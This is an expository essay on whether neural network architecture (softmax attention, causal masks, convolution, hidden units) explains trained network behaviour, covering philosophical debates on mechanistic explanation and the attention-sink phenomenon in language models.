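# Architectural motifs as mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour

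## Architecture, learned weights and mechanistic explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function composed of many simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The operations, their order and their connections make up the network's architecture, which its designers fix before training. The network's behaviour also depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Designers copy what has worked, so some patterns recur across architectures. These patterns are called architectural motifs.

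Researchers often explain what a trained network does by citing an architectural motif. For example, they may trace a language model's poor use of facts in the middle of a long document to the rule that lets each word draw only on the words before it. Researchers disagree about whether such a link explains the behaviour or only identifies a condition under which training produced it. The dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what the standard architectures compute and what the participants mean by "mechanism".

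### What designers fix and what training sets

A network with two inputs is enough to show the division. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, and let the network compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + b_1)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ w_{21}x_1 + w_{22}x_2 + b_2)$$
$$y = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + c$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hidden units (neither input nor output), and the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. All of this is part of the architecture, which does not fix the values of the nine weights $w$, $b$, $v$ and $c$.

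Suppose training arrives at $h_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$. Then $h_1$ is the number of inputs that equal 1, and $h_2$ is 1 only if both do. With $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, the network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. With $y = h_1 - h_2$ it computes ordinary "or", and with $y = h_2$ it computes "and". The architecture alone does not determine which of these functions a trained copy would compute.

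The architecture does, however, limit which functions the network can compute. Without the hidden units, the output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, with any value above ½ read as "yes". This network can still compute "and" (with $x_1+x_2-1$) and "or" (with $x_1+x_2$), but it cannot compute "exclusive or", however it is trained. "Exclusive or" requires $b$ to be at most ½, and both $w_1+b$ and $w_2+b$ to exceed ½. Adding the last two and subtracting $b$ gives $w_1+w_2+b > 1-b \geq$ ½, so the network answers "yes" when both inputs are 1, where the correct answer is "no". An architectural ablation retrains a network with one motif removed or replaced and all else as equal as possible. Here it would show that "exclusive or" depends on the hidden units, but explaining how the intact network computes it requires the values of its nine parameters.

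Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe architectures in much the same way. Neuroconnectionism is their name for the use of artificial neural networks as models of brains and behaviour. They point out that even eight units can be wired in $2^{64}$ ways, about 18 quintillion, because each unit may or may not send a connection to each of the eight. Researchers therefore "constrain the connectivity motifs" by choosing an architecture that determines which connections are possible. Training then finds the weights within that space, and ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition architecture, has over 23 million weights.

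Their main example of a constraint, the convolutional layer, works differently from the hidden units above. The units of one feature map all respond to the same pattern, each in its own patch of the image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. A network without this constraint could in principle learn the same detectors, but it would have to learn them separately at each location. So a motif can make a function impossible for a network to compute, or it can merely make some functions easier to learn than others (an inductive bias). The second effect is much harder to establish by argument alone.

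### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine-translation system, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the translation. Most language models today use a single stack, which predicts the next piece of text from the text so far.

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in Vaswani and colleagues' English–German system). A learned table then maps each token to a vector called its embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers in their base model.

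From here on there is one vector for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. This addition is called a residual connection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream. It is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, a learned matrix called the unembedding turns each vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

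Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only the embedding and the unembedding. Because nothing in this model carries information from one position to another, it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In a full transformer, only attention carries information between positions.

Attention begins with three learned matrices, which produce from the vector at each position $i$ a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

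$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into shares, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

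$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For example, if three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the shares, since only the differences between scores matter. The shares are always positive and sum to one, however low the scores are. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights.

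The shares $a_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern. They are activations, like $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the small network, because the network computes them anew for every text, although practitioners also call them "attention weights". The softmax is part of the architecture, and the matrices that produce the queries and keys are learned weights. The attention pattern depends on both and on the text.

Each attention layer runs several copies of this operation, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 base model has eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer simply add their outputs to the residual stream, and that each head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what information moves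 and in what form it arrives.

During training, a language model predicts every next token in a text at once, so it needs a causal mask to stop each position from attending to later tokens, which include the one it must predict. The mask has no learned parameters. Before the softmax, it sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever position $j$ comes after position $i$, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get zero attention weight. The first token can therefore draw only on itself, the tenth on the first ten positions, and every token can draw on the first.

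The attention formula does not use token positions. Without a mask, shuffling the input tokens would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. With a causal mask, a single layer's output at the last position would depend on which tokens came before it, but not on their order. To supply order information, Vaswani and colleagues added a positional encoding to each embedding, a fixed vector of sines and cosines of the position with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$. They chose these functions because, for any fixed offset $k$, the encoding of position $p + k$ is a linear function of the encoding of position $p$, which they expected to make relative position easy to learn. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results, so positional encodings can be either fixed by the architecture or learned as weights.

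After attention comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is the small network of the previous pages at scale. In the base model it expands the 512 numbers at a position to 2,048 hidden units, applies ReLU and projects the result back to 512:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

The MLP treats each position separately and uses the same weights at all of them. MLPs have been harder to understand than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and named this as a major weakness. An attention layer and an MLP together form one block, and designers fix the number of blocks in advance. The original transformer has six in each stack, and GPT-3 has 96. Every token passes through all of them, however hard the prediction is.

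### State-space models

A transformer that generates text has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space model carries the past forward in a memory of fixed size, the state. In the version that Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, take as their starting point, each step updates the state $h_t$, a list of $N$ numbers, and computes an output $y_t$ from it:

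$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input and $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state is kept. If $\alpha_t$ stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 35 per cent of its size after ten steps. The model computes $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token using learned weights, so it can retain one token for a long time and discard another immediately. Gu and Dao, in *Mamba* (2023), called this selectivity and compared designs by how they compress context. In their account, attention does not compress the context at all, which makes it effective but inefficient, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as good as what its finite state retains. Lahoti and colleagues still describe transformers as the industry standard, but fixed-memory layers now also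 appear alongside attention in large hybrid models.

### Three meanings of "motif"

Softmax attention, the causal mask, the residual connection and the fixed-size state are architectural motifs, meaning structures that designers build into a network. "Motif" has two other meanings in related work, and a writer who mixes these meanings can make a finding about learned structure look like a finding about design.

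Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1 by tracing the weights that connect its features, which are the image properties that its units or combinations of units respond to. They define a circuit motif as a recurring, abstract pattern in the circuits they found. One example is "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other, and then merges them in units that respond to either. Another is equivariance, where the weights that build a family of curve detectors rotate with the orientation of the curve. The network learned both patterns in training. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define a motif more broadly, as a repeated pattern of features or circuits that emerges across different models and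 tasks. Calling a pattern a motif in this sense is partly a claim about universality, for which Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence.

Olah's group took the word "motif" from biology, where it also has a purely statistical meaning. In *Network motifs* (2002), Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues defined a network motif as a pattern of interconnections that occurs significantly more often in a network than in randomised networks. They found such patterns in biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. The motifs shared by food webs differed from those shared by the gene networks of a bacterium and a yeast. Anyone with a wiring diagram can count network motifs, whether in a cell or a trained artificial network, but the count alone doesn't establish what a frequent subgraph does.

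### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. For example, a toilet cistern stops filling because a float rises with the water and moves an arm, which closes the inlet valve when the water reaches a certain height. The explanation has to include how the parts are organised, because the same float, arm and valve would not stop the water if they were disconnected. Someone who has only noticed that the cistern always fills in ninety seconds can predict when the water will stop, but cannot explain how it stops.

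One can ask how the cistern works and how it came to be that way, and both questions have mechanistic answers. One can likewise ask how a trained network computes its output and how training led it to do so in that way. For the small "exclusive or" network, the answer to the first question is that one unit gives the number of inputs that are on, the other responds only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. The architecture supplies the parts of this account and some of the organisation, but what the units do depends on the weights. Explanation from architecture works better for softmax, because part of what softmax does (producing positive shares that sum to one) is the same whatever the weights are.

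The meaning of "mechanistic" has changed in neural network research, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses in *Mechanistic?*. The narrow technical use requires causal mechanisms that account for the path from input to output at the level of the network's intermediate representations. It therefore excludes tests of outputs alone and mere correlations between activations and inputs, and it is the only one of the four close to the kind of explanation given for the cistern. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers work from the community that calls itself mechanistic interpretability, and the other covers all interpretability research on AI. Some researchers want an even stricter standard than the narrow technical use, a complete causal pathway from input to output, which most early work in the field would not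 meet.

### Methods for studying a trained network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but, as Bereska and Gavves caution, it does not show that the network uses that information, and it may result more from the probe's own learning than from the network.

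Circuit analysis looks for a subset of a trained network's components and connections, called a circuit, that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually test a circuit by checking whether it alone closely reproduces the full network's performance on a narrow task. They then try to explain what each component contributes.

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, replaces an internal activation with the one from another input to test whether that activation affects the output. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, a researcher records the activations for a text about the Colosseum, then runs the network on a text about the Eiffel Tower and inserts one of the recorded activations. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation affects the location the network predicts.

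An attribution graph maps how a network produced one output from one input. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active inside the network and the output, and each edge has a number that estimates how much one node contributed to another. Researchers usually compute the graph on a simplified stand-in for the network, so they have to check its edges by intervening on the original network.

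## Can a network's architecture explain what it does after training?

Probes, activation patching and attribution graphs examine a network after training. Philosophers disagree about whether its architecture, chosen before training, can also explain its behaviour. Some hold that training builds the mechanism, so an explanation has to describe what training built. Others hold that an architecture is a general description of a mechanism that many trained networks share. Still others think that architecture explains as a mathematical impossibility does, without describing a mechanism. These views conflict less than they seem to, because their defenders are mostly answering different questions.

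### The case for learned structure

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by splitting a behaviour into sub-functions, assigning each one to a part of the network, and testing the assignment by experiment. They focus on "the learned structure that emerges through the automated training procedures". They set aside what programmers specify beforehand, in which they include the number of layers, the connectivity of the units, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning algorithm.

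Their main reason is that the parts that matter do not exist before training. Designers specify neurons and layers, but training gives these units roles that programmers do not usually anticipate, and a role may belong to a group of units spread over several layers. Their example is the curve detectors that Olah's group studied in InceptionV1. The circuit behind them spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and nothing in the architecture separates it from the rest of the network. Early units respond to simple oriented edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into clean curves.

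Olah's group tested this account in two ways. The supposed curve detectors might have been responding to a few particular curved objects, so the researchers showed them synthetic curves and found that neither fill nor colour affected the response. One researcher then set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following the description of the trained circuit, and the two circuits responded very similarly to the same images. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. The hand-set weights were based on the account of the circuit, because the architecture alone did not determine them.

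CLIP is a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Nobody expected this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers who looked inside the model found high-level neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand. An engineer could not have identified these neurons from CLIP's design specification alone, because training created their roles.

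Both examples show that architecture is not enough to explain what a particular network does, though Kästner and Crook concede that it constrains the kind of functional structure that can emerge. One worry about their programme is that researchers could never analyse large models as fast as companies release them. Kästner and Crook answer that designers are converging on similar architectures, so findings about one model may carry over to the next. This answer only works if architecture has a good deal of influence on the functional structure that emerges in training.

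They also expect findings to carry over because of Cao and Yamins's principle that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar functional organisation. But this principle attributes the convergence to the task. If the task were the whole reason, networks with quite different architectures would end up with similar circuits, and architecture would explain little. Whether the task or the architecture matters more for a given circuit is an empirical question.

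### Architecture as a mechanism that many networks share

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner asks why deep convolutional networks succeed at so many tasks on which earlier neural networks struggled. He argues that their architecture combines two operations that together make them good at abstraction. The weights of one network could not explain this success, because it is common to networks that classify photographs, recognise speech and choose moves in board games.

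Convolution applies the same feature detector at every location in an image. Pooling then merges the responses of neighbouring detectors, often by keeping only the largest. This makes the network tolerant of small changes in how a feature appears. Suppose three neighbouring edge detectors respond with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. If the edge moves slightly, the responses might become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The maximum is 0.9 both times, so the next layer receives the same signal.

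Repeating this over many layers makes the network increasingly tolerant of what Buckner calls nuisance variation, such as differences in position or rotation that do not affect what an object is. Views of a chair from the left and from the right produce very different pixels, but after enough layers their representations can lie close together. Buckner calls the whole process transformational abstraction.

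Buckner makes a similar argument about AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined convolutional networks with a tree search, which simulates possible sequences of future moves. Some commentators emphasised the search, but Buckner replies that weaker programs such as Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi already used the same kind. With its search switched off, AlphaGo still beat Pachi in 85 per cent of games, even though Pachi simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. This is good evidence that the networks, more than the search, set AlphaGo apart from its predecessors, but it is weaker evidence about convolution because the comparison includes no non-convolutional network trained on the same games.

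Buckner ultimately wants to explain abstraction in the mammalian brain, and he asks whether convolutional networks describe the mechanism there. By the standard he adopts, a mechanistic model's components and their organisation have to correspond to real parts of the brain, and the model should predict the effects of intervening on those parts.

Convolutional networks have trouble meeting this standard. Their wiring follows an older theory of the visual cortex, in which simple and complex cells have distinct patterns of connections. Later anatomical work found no such difference in their connections. The networks also make mistakes that people do not. Adding a small amount of carefully chosen noise to an image can make a network confidently misclassify it, even though the image looks unchanged to a person. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

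Buckner responds by describing the mechanism in less detail. He borrows the idea of a generic mechanism from Catherine Stinson, who developed it partly to make sense of neural network models in psychology. In *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, Stinson (2013) treats generic mechanisms as the real counterparts of abstract types, with causal powers that all their instances share. On this view, a model can get individual neurons wrong and still describe a mechanism correctly at a more general level. *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2022) also uses philosophical work on idealisation to make sense of neural network models. Buckner's generic mechanism alternates linear operations, which detect features, with nonlinear ones, which provide tolerance.

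Explanation by architectural motif applies more easily to artificial networks than to brains. Researchers don't yet know whether cortex contains anything like convolution and pooling, but a network designed with these operations still contains them after training. The operations could explain behaviour that all such networks share, such as tolerating small shifts in an image, but they would not explain why CLIP mistakes a labelled apple for a phone.

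Even at this general level, reasoning from the design can lead to wrong predictions. Buckner cites measurements by Hong and colleagues (2016), who found that in networks trained to discriminate between objects, information about an object's position and size was most accessible in the deepest layers. Someone who looked only at the pooling operation might have expected those layers to retain the least of this information, since pooling discards details of exactly how a feature appeared. Buckner suggests that any property of an object becomes easier to represent once the network has represented the object itself, which may well be right.

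### Architecture as a constraint

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, defends a different type of explanation. A topological explanation cites the pattern of connections in a system, or the shape of a space of data, instead of tracing what individual parts do. For example, one can explain why a disease spreads quickly through a population by showing that short chains of contacts link most of its members, without following the infection from person to person.

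Rabiza takes his conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. That $a$ has property $F$ topologically explains why $b$ has property $G$ if and only if:

- $a$ has $F$, and $F$ is a topological property;
- $b$ has $G$, and $G$ is an empirical property;
- if $a$ had had a different property $F'$ instead of $F$, then $b$ would have had $G'$ instead of $G$;
- the fact that $a$ has $F$ answers the question why $b$ has $G$.

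Often $a$ and $b$ are the same system. Rabiza illustrates the conditions with a small classifier from a 2014 essay by Olah. Its inputs are points on a line. Class A lies between −⅓ and ⅓, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −⅔ and from ⅔ to 1. The network has one hidden unit, which computes $h = \sigma(wx + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that always increases.

This network cannot separate the classes. The points −1, 0 and 1, for example, belong to B, A and B. If $w$ is positive, then $h(-1) < h(0) < h(1)$, and if $w$ is negative the order reverses. Either way, the A point stays between the two B points. The output draws only one boundary, so it cannot put the middle point on one side and both outer points on the other. Adding more layers of one unit each doesn't help, because they also preserve or reverse the order. A network with two hidden units can separate the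 classes. One unit can switch on above −½ and the other above ½, and a point belongs to A if only the first is on.

Rabiza calls this explanation by constraint, a notion he takes from Marc Lange. Better training could not have prevented the failure, because the network had to fail whatever its weights. The proof in the previous section that a network without hidden units cannot compute "exclusive or" has the same form.

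Rabiza names "having one hidden unit" as the topological property that explains the failure, but the failure also depends on the shape of the activation function. If the hidden unit computed $|x|$, the network would succeed with the same wiring, because every A point would give at most ⅓ and every B point at least ⅔. So the wiring explains the failure only together with the activation function, which is also part of the architecture.

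The other problem is with the condition about what would have happened otherwise. Rabiza writes that with two or more hidden units the model would classify the data accurately, but it would do so only if training found suitable weights. Architecture can fully explain why every network of some type fails at a task, since one proof can cover all possible weights, but when a network succeeds, its architecture explains only why success was possible.

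Rabiza thinks topological explanation is most useful for large models, where he doubts that researchers can separate the parts. If the behaviour of each component depends on its interactions with many others, studying them one at a time will not reveal how the whole works. Kästner and Crook respond to the same worry by arguing that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts to decompose a network can reveal how decomposable it is. The curve circuit supports their view for the early layers of one image model, but it doesn't show whether language models with hundreds of billions of parameters can be decomposed.

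So far, the topological evidence on larger networks is mostly correlational, as Rabiza acknowledges. Corneanu and colleagues (2020) used the pattern of correlated activity in trained networks to predict accuracy on unseen images, with errors between 4.6 and 8.45 per cent. The prediction is useful, but nobody had changed the pattern to test whether that would change accuracy.

A study by Stier and Granitzer (2019) deals more directly with architecture. They generated 10,000 wiring diagrams at random, turned each into a network and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. Networks that mixed long and short paths from input to output tended to be more accurate. Rabiza finds it plausible that a less varied mixture would have lowered accuracy, because short paths make training easier and long ones allow more processing. He does not call this dependence causal, since he regards topological explanations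 as generally non-causal. Accuracy also correlated with other properties of the wiring, such as variation in how many connections each unit had, so the study doesn't show which property mattered.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), also treats architecture as a constraint, but he asks when scientists may regard a network as a representation of the thing they study, such as a protein, and not just as a source of predictions. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Its designers built in the requirement that estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, as real distances always do. Under this rule, the distance between two points cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third.

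Kieval calls such a choice indirect characterisation. Scientists may be unable to say what the trained network's internal parts stand for, but the fit between its design and what they know about proteins gives them some reason to think it has learned real structure, and more reason than a general-purpose architecture would. Further evidence could override this reason. It supports trust in what the network implies about proteins, but it does not explain how the network reaches its predictions.

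### One architecture, two behaviours

The main objection to explaining behaviour by architecture goes as follows:

1. Whatever explains a behaviour must make a difference to it. If it had been otherwise, the behaviour would have been otherwise.
2. Two networks can have the same architecture and behave differently after training.
3. Something that is the same in both networks cannot account for the difference between them.
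4. So the architecture does not explain the behaviour of either network.

The first three steps are sound, but the conclusion does not follow. Step 3 concerns the difference between two particular networks, whereas step 4 concerns their behaviour in general. To explain a behaviour is to explain why it occurred rather than something else, and the answer depends on what the "something else" is. The small networks from the previous section make this easy to check:

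| | Trained on "or" | Trained on "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| With hidden units | can compute it | can compute it |
| Without hidden units | can compute it | cannot compute it |

The two networks in the top row have the same architecture, but if training succeeds they compute different functions because their training examples differ. The two networks in the right-hand column had the same examples, but only one of them can compute "exclusive or", because of its hidden units. So whether architecture or training explains the behaviour of the network at the top right depends on what we compare it with.

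If the objection were sound, it would also rule out training data as an explanation of behaviour. Two networks can learn from the same examples and behave differently, as those in the right-hand column do, so by the same reasoning the examples would explain neither network's behaviour. Few people would accept that, even among those who think architecture explains nothing.

The architecture explains why the network at the bottom right fails, because no choice of weights would have worked. A defender of learned structure could object that the weights seem to be the real explanation in every case, since together with the architecture they determine exactly what a network outputs for any input. For this network, though, citing the weights would wrongly suggest that other weights might have done better.

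A difference in what two networks can do does not by itself show that a motif is responsible. Convolutional networks did better than the networks of the 1980s and 1990s, but the two groups differ in more than convolution and pooling. Buckner denies that modern networks are merely the older ones with more computing power. Establishing this would require comparing networks with and without convolution and pooling, given the same data and computing power. The small example avoids this problem because its two rows differ only in the hidden units, and it uses a proof instead of an experiment.

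### The contrast argument applied to image classifiers

The argument also works for real image classifiers, but the evidence is less clear-cut. Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019), whose work Rabiza describes in detail, examined the first layer of trained convolutional networks. Its filters are small grids of weights that respond to simple patterns, mostly edges. When arranged by similarity, the filters formed a loop in which neighbouring filters detected edges at slightly different angles. This loop appeared across architectures, depths and datasets, and networks with a clearer loop tended to do better on new images.

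Two of the datasets contain digits. MNIST has handwritten digits on a plain background, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. Networks trained on SVHN had a clearer loop than networks trained on MNIST, and they also performed better on the other dataset. The architecture can't explain why the SVHN networks generalise better, because the networks differ in their training images, not their architecture.

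The photographs could also have changed later layers, so that comparison does not show whether the filters themselves matter. To test this, Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained identical networks on MNIST under three conditions. They fixed the first layer by hand to an ideal loop of edge detectors in one, fixed it to random values in another, and let it learn in the third. On the house numbers, the networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the others. All three conditions used the same training images, so the filters caused the difference in accuracy.

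It is unclear whether an explanation that cites hand-set edge filters counts as an explanation from architecture. Filters are ordinarily weights, because training sets them, but they are part of the architecture if a designer fixes them before training. Filters with the same values respond to the same edges either way, so an account of what they contribute to recognising a digit should still be mechanistic when a person chose those values. Kästner and Crook can accept this, since they count anything that serves a function in the system as a component, whether or not designers specified it. Their case against architecture is then best read as a warning that most of the important components are learned.

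Other comparisons count against particular architectural explanations. Buckner notes that adversarial examples made for one convolutional network often fool others with very different architectures and training sets, and even systems that use other machine-learning techniques. If systems without convolution make the same mistakes, convolution cannot explain why some systems make them and others don't. Most of these images do not fool people, and an explanation of that difference between people and machines would have to cite something that the vulnerable systems have in common.

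Buckner also mentions that convolutional networks, like children, tend to categorise objects by shape rather than colour. This preference could come from convolution, which detects edges well, or from training images in which shape predicts the category better than colour does. The resemblance to children is consistent with both explanations. A researcher could test the role of the data by training the same architecture on images in which colour is the better guide, and the role of convolution by replacing the convolutional layers and keeping the original images. If each change weakened the preference for shape, the preference would depend on both the architecture and the data.

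### Four tests for an explanation from architecture

A mechanistic explanation has to cover a system's parts and their organisation. Rabiza adds that an explanation has to cite something that makes a difference, and Kästner and Crook add that researchers have to check the explanation against the trained network. Combining these requirements with the argument about contrasts gives four tests, though none of these philosophers proposes them as a list.

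1. **The contrast is explicit.** The explanation specifies which other network or behaviour it compares the observed one with.
2. **The steps are there.** It traces how the motif leads to the behaviour, one operation at a time.
3. **Changing the motif alone changes the behaviour.** Researchers have retrained the network without the motif, or have proved what would happen.
4. **The trained network uses the motif in that way.** Measurements and interventions on the trained network confirm the steps.

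The first test mostly rules out explanations that answer a different question from the one asked. For example, the fact that an image classifier is a convolutional network could explain why it tolerates small shifts better than some other type of network, but not why it tolerates them better than another convolutional network with the same design.

Explanations that only pair a motif with a behaviour fail the second test. Buckner's account of pooling passes it for small shifts, because one can follow the numbers from one layer to the next. Measurements by Hong and colleagues show that a plausible series of steps can still lead to a wrong prediction, so passing this test is not enough.

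The third test is difficult to apply because it concerns one property alone. Removing a layer also removes its parameters, and rewiring a network usually changes several properties of its graph at once. Rabiza thinks it may sometimes be impossible to isolate one property, so researchers may have to match the networks as closely as they can in other respects, such as size and training data. A proof avoids this problem, but it applies to a real network only if the network satisfies its assumptions. The proof about one hidden unit, for example, does not apply to a network whose activation function can fold the line.

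The fourth test is necessary because a motif can affect training without having much to do with how the trained network produces the behaviour. Residual connections make very deep networks easier to train, so a network without them may perform badly at a task only because it trained badly at everything. Such an ablation reveals a condition under which training produces the behaviour. To support a claim about how the trained network produces it, researchers have to intervene on that network, for example by activation patching, and find that the behaviour changes as expected from the proposed steps. Even then, more than one circuit may account for the same behaviour.

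If a motif makes a behaviour impossible, the trained network has no learned mechanism for it. The fourth test then only requires checking that the network meets the assumptions of the impossibility proof.

The experiment with edge detectors passes some of these tests. It clearly contrasts an ideal loop with random or freely learned filters, and it does well on the third test because only the first layer differed between the conditions. It is weaker on the second. It makes intuitive sense that edge detectors at all angles would help a network read house numbers, but nobody has traced how later layers use them. As for the fourth, the researchers showed that adding the loop improves performance on unfamiliar images, but Rabiza points out that they never removed the loop from a network that had learned it. It is still an open question whether ordinary networks generalise well because they have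 learned one.

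## Softmax attention and the attention sink

In large language models, many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 99 per cent of heads met this standard on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random strings of tokens, so the sink depends little on the text's meaning.

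The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute at some position still has to attend to something. If one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can attend to that token and change almost nothing.

### How a head writes almost nothing

Suppose a head is processing the tenth token of a text. The first token has a score of 6, and the other nine have a score of 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first token's share is

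$$\frac{403}{403 + 9} \approx 0.98$$

and each of the others gets about 0.002. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head's output is only about 2 per cent of the average of the other nine values. Adding this small vector to the residual stream hardly changes it. With ten equal scores, the output would have been 90 per cent of that average, whether or not any of the nine tokens mattered.

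Lowering all the attention scores equally doesn't reduce a head's output, because the softmax weights stay the same. The head could write almost nothing if every token's value vector were close to zero, but then it could not write much at any position.

ReLU attention doesn't have this problem. Each weight is $\max(0, s_{ij})$, and the weights don't have to add up to one. If all ten scores are negative, all ten weights are zero, so the head attends to nothing and outputs zero.

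The causal mask makes the first token a convenient sink, because every position can attend to it and its keys and values don't depend on the rest of the text. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens. Its keys were also small, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gave it high attention scores.

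A sink also needs a higher score in a longer text to keep the same share of attention. With 999 other tokens at a score of 0, a first token with a score of 6 gets only 29 per cent of the attention, and it would need a score of about 10.7 to get back to 98 per cent. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that the same dilution also reduces useful attention. As they added documents, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

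### A task that softmax attention cannot do without a sink

The example shows that a sink lets a head do nothing, but it doesn't show that a softmax network needs one. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a softmax network does need a sink for one artificial task.

Each sequence in this task starts with a fixed marker. One later token, at a random position $j$, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Every token is a vector in which three coordinates indicate whether it is the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except that the marker has none. At the trigger, the network should output the average of all the tokens after the marker, including the trigger itself:

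$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

At every other position it should output zero. Ran-Milo measures a network by its worst error at any position in any possible sequence, and proves three theorems:

- In a single layer of softmax attention, the marker must be a sink at every position except the trigger. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, if the worst error is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the marker receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at all those positions.
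- In a stack of softmax attention layers, there must be a sink somewhere. If the worst error is small enough and the trigger is at position 3 or later, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some layer gives the marker at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at some position other than the marker and the trigger.
- A single layer of ReLU attention can do the task perfectly while giving the marker no attention at any position except possibly the trigger.

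One example is enough to prove the ReLU result. Let the score be 1 if the current token is the trigger and the other token is not the marker, and 0 otherwise. Ran-Milo divides ReLU weights by the number of tokens after the marker, so at the trigger each of those $j-1$ tokens gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which produces the average. At every other position, all the weights are zero.

The proof for a single softmax layer is by contradiction. Suppose a network makes almost no error, but at some ordinary position it often gives a substantial share of its attention to ordinary tokens. Its output there must be close to zero. Ran-Milo shows that each ordinary token's contribution (its share of attention multiplied by its value) must then also be close to zero. Where the share is substantial, the value must be tiny, so the network has to map many different ordinary tokens to values near zero.

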